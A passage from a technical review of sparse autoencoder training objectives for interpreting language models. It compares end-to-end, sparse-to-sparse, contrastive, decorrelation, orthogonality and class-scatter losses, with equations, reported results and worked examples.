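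So the method has not been shown to help someone who wants a short list of features. The task prior might help, but Deshpande tested it only on synthetic data. In those tests, it reduced distortion for the chosen family of tasks by 25% without hurting reconstruction, and it beat the standard loss in all ten runs. The benefit barely changed when the prior's weight varied by a factor of 16, so the sudden switch between directions in the simple example did not appear in a sparse dictionary.

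### End-to-end SAEs

Braun and colleagues took a more direct approach in 2024. They inserted the rebuilt state into the model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE to reproduce the original output distribution $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \phi\,\|\mathbf{f}\|_1.$$

The loss no longer contains any reconstruction error, and training changes only the SAE's weights. In the two-direction example, dropping the unused direction no longer increases the loss, so training keeps the used one without anyone having to specify which one it is.

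The risk is that the SAE could reach the right output by a route the model doesn't normally take. A second version therefore also compares the hidden states $\mathbf{h}^{(k)}$ at every later layer $k$ with their values $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}$ when the SAE is in place:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l}\sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1}\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)} - \mathbf{h}^{(k)}\|_2^2,$$

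where $l$ is the SAE's layer and $L$ is the number of layers. This brings back some of the original problem. The residual stream carries an unused direction forwards unless a layer removes it, so dropping it raises the error at later layers too. The weight $\beta_l$ determines how much that matters. At layer 10, where this version dropped the useless component, the weight was 0.05, compared with 2.5 at the earlier layers that the team studied.

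The team trained dictionaries of 46,080 features on GPT-2 Small. For layer 6, they compared three SAEs that disturbed the model's predictions to a similar degree:

| Training | Active features per token | Features not dead | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

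Both end-to-end versions needed far fewer active features. Their decoder directions were also less similar to each other, which suggests less splitting. For instance, the standard SAE had separate features for "led by", "stop by" and "posted by", while the version with later layers had features that responded to "by" in many contexts. Whether this is an improvement depends on the task, because someone looking for authors' names might want a separate feature for "posted by".

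Reconstruction was considerably worse. At layer 6, the rebuilt states were on average 31% as long as the originals in the output-only version and 56% as long in the version with later layers, compared with 92% for the standard SAE. This shrinkage does not necessarily damage the output, because the model rescales its hidden states before each layer processes them. Interpretability scores from a language model did not fall in the version with later layers, but in Olmo and colleagues' study, human raters found end-to-end features slightly less interpretable than the others.

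More seriously for anyone who wants to select features, two training runs of the output-only version with different seeds gave quite different features, so many sets of features can apparently produce the same output. Adding the later layers made the features about as reproducible as a standard SAE's. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as a standard SAE.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. The method trains an ordinary SAE and switches to a mixed loss for the last 25 million tokens:

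$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

with $\alpha$ reset on every batch so that the two terms are equally large. This reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20% to 50%. On Gemma 2 2B it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time, except with only 20 active features per token.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that better output fidelity means better features. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which can adjust each weight matrix along only two directions, achieved more than half of the improvement. Much of the error therefore seems to be simple and shared across features, rather than caused by wrong concepts in the dictionary.

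Karvonen also ran the SAEs through SAEBench, a set of tests that includes detecting concepts with single features and removing concepts by ablation. Fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than standard ones on several tests, including feature absorption, even though they changed the model's predictions less. In ReLU SAEs, the short fine-tuning improved concept detection but made it harder to remove a misleading cue from a classifier. In TopK SAEs, its effects were smaller and less consistent. Karvonen notes that the benchmark may favour tidy features over those the model uses, so a lower score doesn't prove that end-to-end features are less faithful to the model.

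### Sparse-to-sparse learning

End-to-end training must run the language model forwards and backwards at every step. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) uses the output directly only at the last layer, then passes its influence back through the features one layer at a time.

Their networks are transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the next layer's hidden state instead of rebuilding the current one. The transcoder at layer $t$ turns $\mathbf{h}^{(t)}$ into a sparse code $\mathbf{z}^{(t)}$ and decodes it into a prediction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(t+1)}$. Training has two phases:

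1. With 64 active features per token, each transcoder minimises $\|\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(t+1)} - \mathbf{h}^{(t+1)}\|_2^2$. The last one instead minimises the KL divergence between the original output and the output from its prediction.
2. With only 32 active features, training starts again at the last layer, with the same output loss, and works backwards. At each earlier layer, the next layer's encoder $E^{(t+1)}$, now frozen, encodes both the predicted and the actual hidden state. The loss compares the two codes:

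$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = \|\hat{\mathbf{z}}^{(t+1)} - \mathbf{z}^{(t+1)}\|_2^2, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{z}}^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(E^{(t+1)}\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(t+1)} + \mathbf{b}^{(t+1)},\ 32\big).$$

In the two-direction example, the output loss does not train the last layer to encode the unused direction. If the last layer's code omits that direction, the layer before is not trained to predict it either, and so on back to the first layer. However, the first phase uses squared error, so the unused direction may already have features when the second phase starts, and the second phase then has to remove them.

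The chain follows each token separately, which may be a limitation. Some information matters only because attention later copies it to another token, as with the first letter of "dog" in the spelling experiments. The output at the word's own position doesn't depend on the letter, so the last layer's loss doesn't reward keeping it there. End-to-end training can reward keeping such a feature because its gradient passes through attention.

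The team trained dictionaries on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, and replaced one layer's hidden states at a time. These are averages over the eight models, with the TopK row calculated from the individual results:

| Method | Change in output (KL) | Further change after ablating top features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.083 | 0.107 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.052 | 0.185 |
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.048 | 0.216 |

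The last column averages the effect of ablating the one, two, four or eight most active features. A larger number means these features matter more to the output, which makes them better candidates for output-based selection.

Sparse-to-sparse learning beat end-to-end training on output divergence, which is surprising because end-to-end training minimises that quantity. This may be because the end-to-end SAEs had too little training. For GPT-2 Large, the layers shared a billion tokens in the second phase, or about 28 million each. If the end-to-end SAEs' data was divided in the same way, each SAE was trained on far fewer tokens than the roughly 400 million Braun and colleagues used per SAE.

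A comparison on GPT-2 Large is more convincing. After the same first phase of training, one version learned to predict the next sparse code while another kept predicting the next hidden state. The sparse target reduced output divergence from 0.068 to 0.046, but it made the prediction of the hidden state slightly worse, leaving 14.2% of its variance unexplained instead of 13.7%.

For steering, the team chose features by difference of means and set each method's strength so that all methods changed the output distribution by the same amount. On GPT-2 Large, sparse-to-sparse features shifted a classifier's probability of positive sentiment by 0.197, compared with 0.174 for end-to-end features and 0.162 for TopK. Sparse-to-sparse features had the largest effect in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task. The other task was answering questions truthfully. The units of the reported gain of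 0.498 on that task are unclear. If they are percentage points, the gain is less than one question in a test set of 163.

The method also makes it easier to follow a selected feature from layer to layer. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" had a clear successor at each layer from 14 to 17. In a sample of 50 features, a language model judged that 72% had the same meaning as their strongest successor, compared with 48% for end-to-end SAEs. The paper has no human ratings of interpretability. Training an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with this method took 12.3 hours, compared with 8.2 for a standard SAE and 50 for an end-to-end one.

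### One task or the model's general output

As published, gradient SAEs, end-to-end SAEs and sparse-to-sparse learning all train features for the model's output in general. They suit someone who wants one dictionary for many questions about what the model does, such as which features lead to an answer. For this use, the short fine-tuning is the easiest to justify because it takes little compute and can start from an existing dictionary.

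These methods don't solve the problem of rare tasks. A feature that matters on one text in 100,000 contributes almost nothing to the average KL divergence, even if it is decisive on that text, so training can favor more common features over it, just as it can under squared error. Training on the task's own prompts would give the feature more weight. One could also replace the next-token loss in a gradient SAE with a task metric, such as the logit of a refusal. None of the experiments tests either change.

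The decoder-preserving SAE is the only one of the four with a built-in way to specify a task, through its prior. It also suits a monitor that may need information the model holds but doesn't express in its next word, such as that a request looks harmful. Preserving readouts protects this information, which training on the output could discard. But a useful prior needs target values for the task, and someone who has those could also train a classifier jointly with the SAE, which researchers have at least tested on language models.

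## Using separation losses from vision on hidden states

Training on the model's output favours features that matter, but it doesn't directly prevent two features from representing nearly the same thing. Vision researchers have several loss terms that could help. Some separate whole codes, so that pictures of different things get different codes, and others separate pairs of features. Researchers have since added both kinds to SAEs on text.

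### Contrastive losses and neighbouring tokens

A contrastive loss needs pairs of inputs that should have similar codes. In vision, a pair is usually two altered copies of one image, such as two different crops. For $N$ pairs with codes $\mathbf{z}_i$ and $\mathbf{z}_i^+$, a common form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\,\mathbf{z}_i^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s(\mathbf{z}_i,\,\mathbf{z}_j^+)/\tau}},$$

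where $s$ is cosine similarity and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss falls as each code becomes more similar to its own partner than to the partners of other codes. With three pairs and $\tau = 1$, a code with a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two has a loss of 0.64. If the other two similarities rise to 0.8, the loss rises to 1.03.

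Text has no obvious equivalent of cropping. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) pair each token with the one before it. The topic of a text usually stays the same from one token to the next, while the grammar changes, so the contrastive loss should favour topic features. They apply it only to the first fifth of the dictionary, the high-level features. These features are also trained to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, and the other features reconstruct what is left.

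The team trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B and tested them on exam questions from MMLU. Classifiers using a few selected features from these SAEs were clearly better at identifying a question's subject, and which question a token came from, than classifiers using features from BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs. The classifiers were about equally good at identifying parts of speech. Reconstruction and interpretability scores hardly changed.

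Tests of other designs on Pythia-160M show how much depends on the choice of pairs. The table gives the change in accuracy, as a fraction, for classifiers with five features:

| Change to the method | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with a random token from the previous 25 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Pull neighbours together without pushing others apart | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

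Pairing more distant tokens made the features better at recognising the individual question but no better at recognising its subject. A feature that recognises one document is useless for a task on new texts, so a longer range isn't necessarily better. In the last row, pulling neighbours together was not enough by itself, which supports including the contrastive part of the loss.

Neighbouring tokens can share a style or a stock phrase as well as a topic. When Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the Temporal SAE on kinds of reasoning, its features depended heavily on cue words. The loss therefore seems to help with topics, but it doesn't make every feature independent of wording.

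Across 30 features used for steering, high-level features also gave a better trade-off between expressing the concept and keeping the text coherent than features from the other SAEs did. Bhalla and colleagues point out that steering usually adds a feature to every token, which is closer to how high-level features normally behave.

### Pushing apart codes that can't be negative

The codes in most vision methods can have negative entries, so two codes can use the same coordinates and still have a cosine similarity of zero, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. SAE activations are never negative, so every feature active in two SAE codes raises their similarity. The similarity can be zero only if the codes share no active features.

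Suppose feature 1 responds to French, feature 2 to football and feature 3 to cooking. A French text about football has the code (2, 1, 0) and a French text about cooking has the code (1, 0, 2). Their similarity is 0.4, all of it from the French feature. To reduce the similarity to zero, training would have to stop that feature from activating on one of the texts, or replace it with separate features for French football and French cooking. The loss can therefore encourage feature splitting. Bhalla and colleagues limit this by leaving most of the dictionary out of the loss, but two documents in a batch can still share a high-level topic.

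They note that similarities between SAE codes lie between 0 and 1, and suggest a simpler, linear loss for future work. The lack of negative similarities probably matters less than the ban on shared features. Even if codes could have negative entries, the average similarity between different codes in a batch of 1,000 couldn't be below about −0.001, because the codes can't all point away from one another.

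Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, use a contrastive loss for a different purpose, making search faster. Their method, Contrastive Sparse Representation, trains a TopK SAE on the output of an embedding model, which turns a whole image or text into one vector. In addition to the reconstruction loss, it uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_i}}{e^{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_i} + \sum_{j\ne i}e^{\mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j}},$$

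where $B$ is the batch size. In this formula, each code is its own partner, so nothing pulls related texts together. The loss falls when codes overlap less, but it also falls when they all get longer. For the two French texts, the loss is 0.05. Doubling both codes reduces it to almost zero without separating them at all, and halving the decoder directions would keep the reconstruction the same.

The team cites a theorem that features trained with a non-negative contrastive loss are identifiable, meaning that the training objective has only one solution. They treat their loss as a variant of the one in the theorem, so the guarantee may not carry over. In their experiments, the method left fewer dead features than an ordinary SAE. With the same computing budget, it also reportedly beat Matryoshka embeddings (which users can shorten by dropping coordinates) by 15% on text retrieval. These are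 good results for search, but they don't show whether single features are useful or whether the loss would work on the hidden states of individual tokens.

### Decorrelating activations

A decorrelation penalty acts on features instead of texts. If two features rise and fall together, one of them may be redundant. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, train an SAE with the loss

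$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{f}\|_1 + \beta\sum_{i\ne j}\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f_j)^2,$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The last term covers every pair of features, while AlignSAE penalises only covariances between slots and free features. The SAE is "task-conditioned" in the sense that it learns only from reasoning questions, 300 from each of three datasets. It takes the average hidden state of a question in GPT-2 Medium and has just 256 features, 13 of them active.

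The experiment provides little evidence about whether the penalty works. Correlations between features looked slightly weaker with the penalty, but some features never varied, which made the correlation calculation fail. Meherab and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as qualitative. Removing the penalty changed their main score only slightly, and they consider that result unreliable too.

The penalty also reduces correlations that a later step largely relies on. After training the SAE, the method fits a graph that predicts each feature from the others with a linear model. The main score doesn't show whether this conflict is a problem, because it measures how far removing a feature changes the graph's predictions, not GPT-2's output.

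### Making decoder directions orthogonal

Two features can have perpendicular decoder directions and always be active together, or similar directions and never be active together. Orthogonality penalties deal only with the directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add

$$\lambda\sum_{i<j}(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)^2$$

to the reconstruction loss of a TopK SAE. The purpose is to make steering cleaner, because steering with one feature also moves the hidden state along similar directions.

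A dictionary's features can't all be perpendicular if they outnumber its dimensions. In this experiment, 65,536 features share the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the average squared similarity between different features can't be below about 0.00042. Random directions already average about 0.00043. The penalty can therefore do little to separate typical pairs, and most of its effect should be on the few strongly aligned pairs. A pair with a similarity of 0.62, like neighbouring days spaced evenly around the weekday circle, adds almost as much to the penalty as 900 random pairs.

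Miller and colleagues trained SAEs with three strengths of the penalty and without it. They then froze the decoder, inserted the SAE into Gemma and fine-tuned Gemma around it on mathematics problems. Accuracy on GSM8K did not differ significantly between versions. In one test, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still solved the problem. They report that the penalty made such swaps more isolated. However, the fine-tuned model learned to work with the SAE's feature directions, so the result doesn't show that the original Gemma uses them.

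*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2025) also penalises high cosine similarity between features, mainly to reduce feature absorption. A feature for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S" must contain some of that direction, so the two features become more similar and the penalty rises. The paper reports 65% less absorption than in traditional SAEs, 9% more distinct features and a 6% improvement in removing misleading cues, with about the same performance on other tasks.

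*OrtSAE* also reports 15% less feature composition, in which independent concepts merge into one feature. *Tree SAE* (2026) measures composition by each feature's highest cosine similarity with another feature, averaged over the dictionary. If *OrtSAE* uses the same measure, its penalty lowers that measure directly, so the 15% drop is weak evidence that fewer concepts merge. The drop in absorption is more informative because its test checks whether features miss words they should detect.

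The penalty may harm rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 100,000 and training uses batches of 4,096 tokens. The reconstruction loss then trains the feature about once every 24 steps, while a penalty on its direction can act at every step. *C²R* (2026) similarly argues that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can destroy rare features early in training. The penalty in *C²R* depends on both how strongly the features activate and how similar their directions are.

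### When the concepts really are correlated

Real concepts often occur together, so a correlation between two features doesn't prove that either is redundant. Suppose 20% of biographies mention a bank as the employer, 20% mention London as the work city, and 15% mention both. Two perfect features with activations of 0 and 1 have a covariance of $0.15 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.11$, so a decorrelation loss penalizes them.

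If the bank feature stays perfect and the London feature is never active on biographies that don't mention London, zero covariance requires the London feature to miss about 69% of those that do. It would be active on all the biographies that mention London without a bank, but on only one in twelve of those that mention both. This closely resembles feature absorption, which separation is meant to prevent.

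Another way to lower the penalty is to use three features, for "bank and London", "bank only" and "London only". No two of them are active together, and the sum of squared covariances falls by about 99%. A biography that mentions both also activates only one feature, so the sparsity penalty favours the same change. A user looking for a London feature would have to find two. The reconstruction loss may discourage these changes, but a strong penalty could still produce a worse dictionary for this task.

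Orthogonality can also distort features. Suppose the language model represents the bank as (1, 0) and London as (0.6, 0.8). If the penalty turns the London feature to (0, 1), the autoencoder must combine 0.8 of the London feature with 0.6 of the bank feature to rebuild a state that contains London alone. The bank feature would then be active on a text that mentions no bank.

A separation penalty on every pair of features may most affect those that rarely occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses a simplified SAE in which training for reconstruction tends to make two features' directions perpendicular when both are active on the same inputs. Features such as "Monday" and "Tuesday" are seldom active together, so their directions can stay similar. The penalty would push these directions apart too, even though their similarity reflects a real group.

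Making directions perpendicular also doesn't remove the cause of absorption. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), a general feature and a more specific one can't both remain in an optimal dictionary, whatever the angle between them, unless they are identical. Absorption stabilises them by preventing them from being active together. This is consistent with the OrtSAE results, since an added penalty changes which dictionaries are optimal, but it suggests that the penalty has to keep counteracting the rest of the loss.

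Two designs are less restrictive. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises overlap between one feature's encoder vector and another's decoder direction. In the London example, the encoder vectors (1, −0.75) for the bank and (0, 1.25) for London separate the two perfectly without changing the decoder directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) selects one feature at a time, subtracts that feature's contribution and selects the next from what remains, with no penalty on pairs. Each new feature therefore explains something the last one did not, but the dictionary as a whole can still contain similar directions.

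### Class-scatter losses

When labels are available, a loss can separate classes instead of individual examples. Fisher's discriminant compares how far apart the class averages are with how much examples vary within each class. Fisher discrimination dictionary learning, a supervised method from image recognition, applies this to sparse codes by adding

$$\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\|\mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{m}_c\|^2 \;-\; \sum_c n_c\|\mathbf{m}_c - \mathbf{m}\|^2 \;+\; \eta\sum_i\|\mathbf{z}_i\|^2$$

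to the training loss. Here $\mathbf{m}_c$ is the average code of class $c$, $n_c$ is its size and $\mathbf{m}$ is the average of all codes. The first sum is the scatter within classes and the second is the scatter between them. The third keeps the codes from growing without limit.

For a single feature and two classes, Fisher's ratio is half the square of Cohen's $d$, the score that Ma and colleagues used to rank reasoning features. A class-scatter loss therefore trains features to do well on a measure close to a label-based ranking score. Its likely effect on an SAE on text is inferred here from the formula, not from experiments.

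The loss would probably reduce feature splitting. Suppose half the articles in a "technology" class are about companies and half about security, and a second class of equal size activates none of the technology features. If each feature has an activation of 2 on the articles it covers, the first two sums come to +0.5 per article with a separate feature for each subtopic, and −1 with one feature for all technology articles. The loss therefore favours the single broad feature, whereas the activation penalty in ClassifSAE favours subtopics. A single feature would suit a user who wants one feature per label, but it would hide the subtopics from someone who wants to understand the class.

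Applying the within-class scatter term to the whole code would probably interfere with reconstruction. Toxic comments differ in language, topic and grammar, and the SAE needs features for all of these to reconstruct the hidden states, but the term would penalise that variation. Applying it only to a reserved part of the code should help.

*Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) describes a related method, SCALPEL, which combines labels with a reserved part of the code. Its loss is contrastive rather than based on scatter, but it also pulls a class together and pushes it away from other texts. The goal is to make a language model forget particular authors in TOFU, a set of questions and answers about people. The method rewrites the texts about each author in several ways, pulls together tokens about the same author, and pushes them away from texts about authors the model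 should remember. It doesn't separate the authors to be forgotten from one another, so they can share features.

The team's reason for adding this loss is that reconstruction neglects narrow targets. In a Qwen model, they measured the energy, or squared size, of the three main directions in background text. It was about 329 times that of the three main directions left in the target texts after removing the background ones. After training, SCALPEL ranks the reserved features by

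$$\frac{\text{average activation on the target}}{\text{average activation on the background} + \varepsilon},$$

with each activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, and subtracts the selected features from the hidden state. A ratio can favour very weak features. With a tiny $\varepsilon$, averages of 0.01 and 0.0001 give a score of 100, while 2 and 0.1 give 20.

Zehavi and colleagues report a substantial improvement over an ordinary SAE and results competitive with two methods that change the model's weights. This suggests that a separation loss that uses labels can help with a narrow task. However, as in G-SAE, every token gets the label of the whole text it comes from.

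### Measuring separation

To measure how well features separate concepts, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compare the distribution of a feature's activations across $k$ concepts. If $p_c$ is the distribution for concept $c$, $\bar p$ is their average and $H$ is entropy in bits, the score is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_c H(p_c)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

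This is the Jensen–Shannon distance, scaled so that 0 means identical distributions and 1 means distributions that never overlap. The numerator equals the mutual information between activation and concept when the concepts are equally common. In the earlier film-review example, feature A would score 0.52, B 0.25 and C 0.08.

On AG News, the average score was 0.37 for the numbers in Gemma 2 2B's hidden state, 0.65 for an SAE with 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with 65,000. The SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets. But the method sets the score to 1 whenever a feature is active for only one concept. Feature B is never active on a negative review, so it would score 1 even though it is inactive on 88% of positive reviews. SAEs have many rarely active features, which may account for some of their advantage.

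A concept-removal test gives the score some practical support, but only for gentle interventions. When the team reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, SAE features worked better than the original neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the team set the selected features to zero, SAE features did better in only 19.

*CE-Bench* (2025) instead uses pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. It averages each feature's activation over each story and takes the largest difference. This shows whether some feature responds to the contrast, but not what else that feature responds to.

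In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested separation with concepts whose correlation they could control. They generated 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied how often pairs such as positive sentiment and science occurred together. They then trained linear probes and several kinds of SAE on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For each concept, they found the feature whose activation correlated best with the label.

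Probes identified the concepts best until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9, although their accuracy began to decline above 0.5. SSAEs, which learn from the difference between the hidden states of two sentences, performed about equally well at every level of correlation. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier typically needed about ten of them to perform best.

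The features looked well separated by these measures, but steering one feature also affected other concepts. The team set one feature to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the last layer to measure the change in every concept. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. For Gemma, with a correlation of 0.1 between the chosen concepts, the average ratio was 0.45 for TopK SAEs and 0.25 for ReLU SAEs. A ratio of 0.45 means that the unintended effects added up to roughly twice the intended one, though they were spread over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense". Steering this strongly may have increased the side effects.

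Stronger correlations in the training data did not consistently make steering less selective, so correlated data can't be the only reason for the side effects. For TopK SAEs, increasing the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the ratio from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but raised it from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma.

Interactions between features don't explain them either. When the team steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, and each feature changed several concepts by itself. Mueller and colleagues conclude that training features to be orthogonal may not separate the mechanisms behind them. None of the SAEs they describe used an orthogonality penalty, so this is a warning about OrtSAE rather than a test of it. Still, it means that low similarity between two features is no substitute for steering each one and measuring what else changes.
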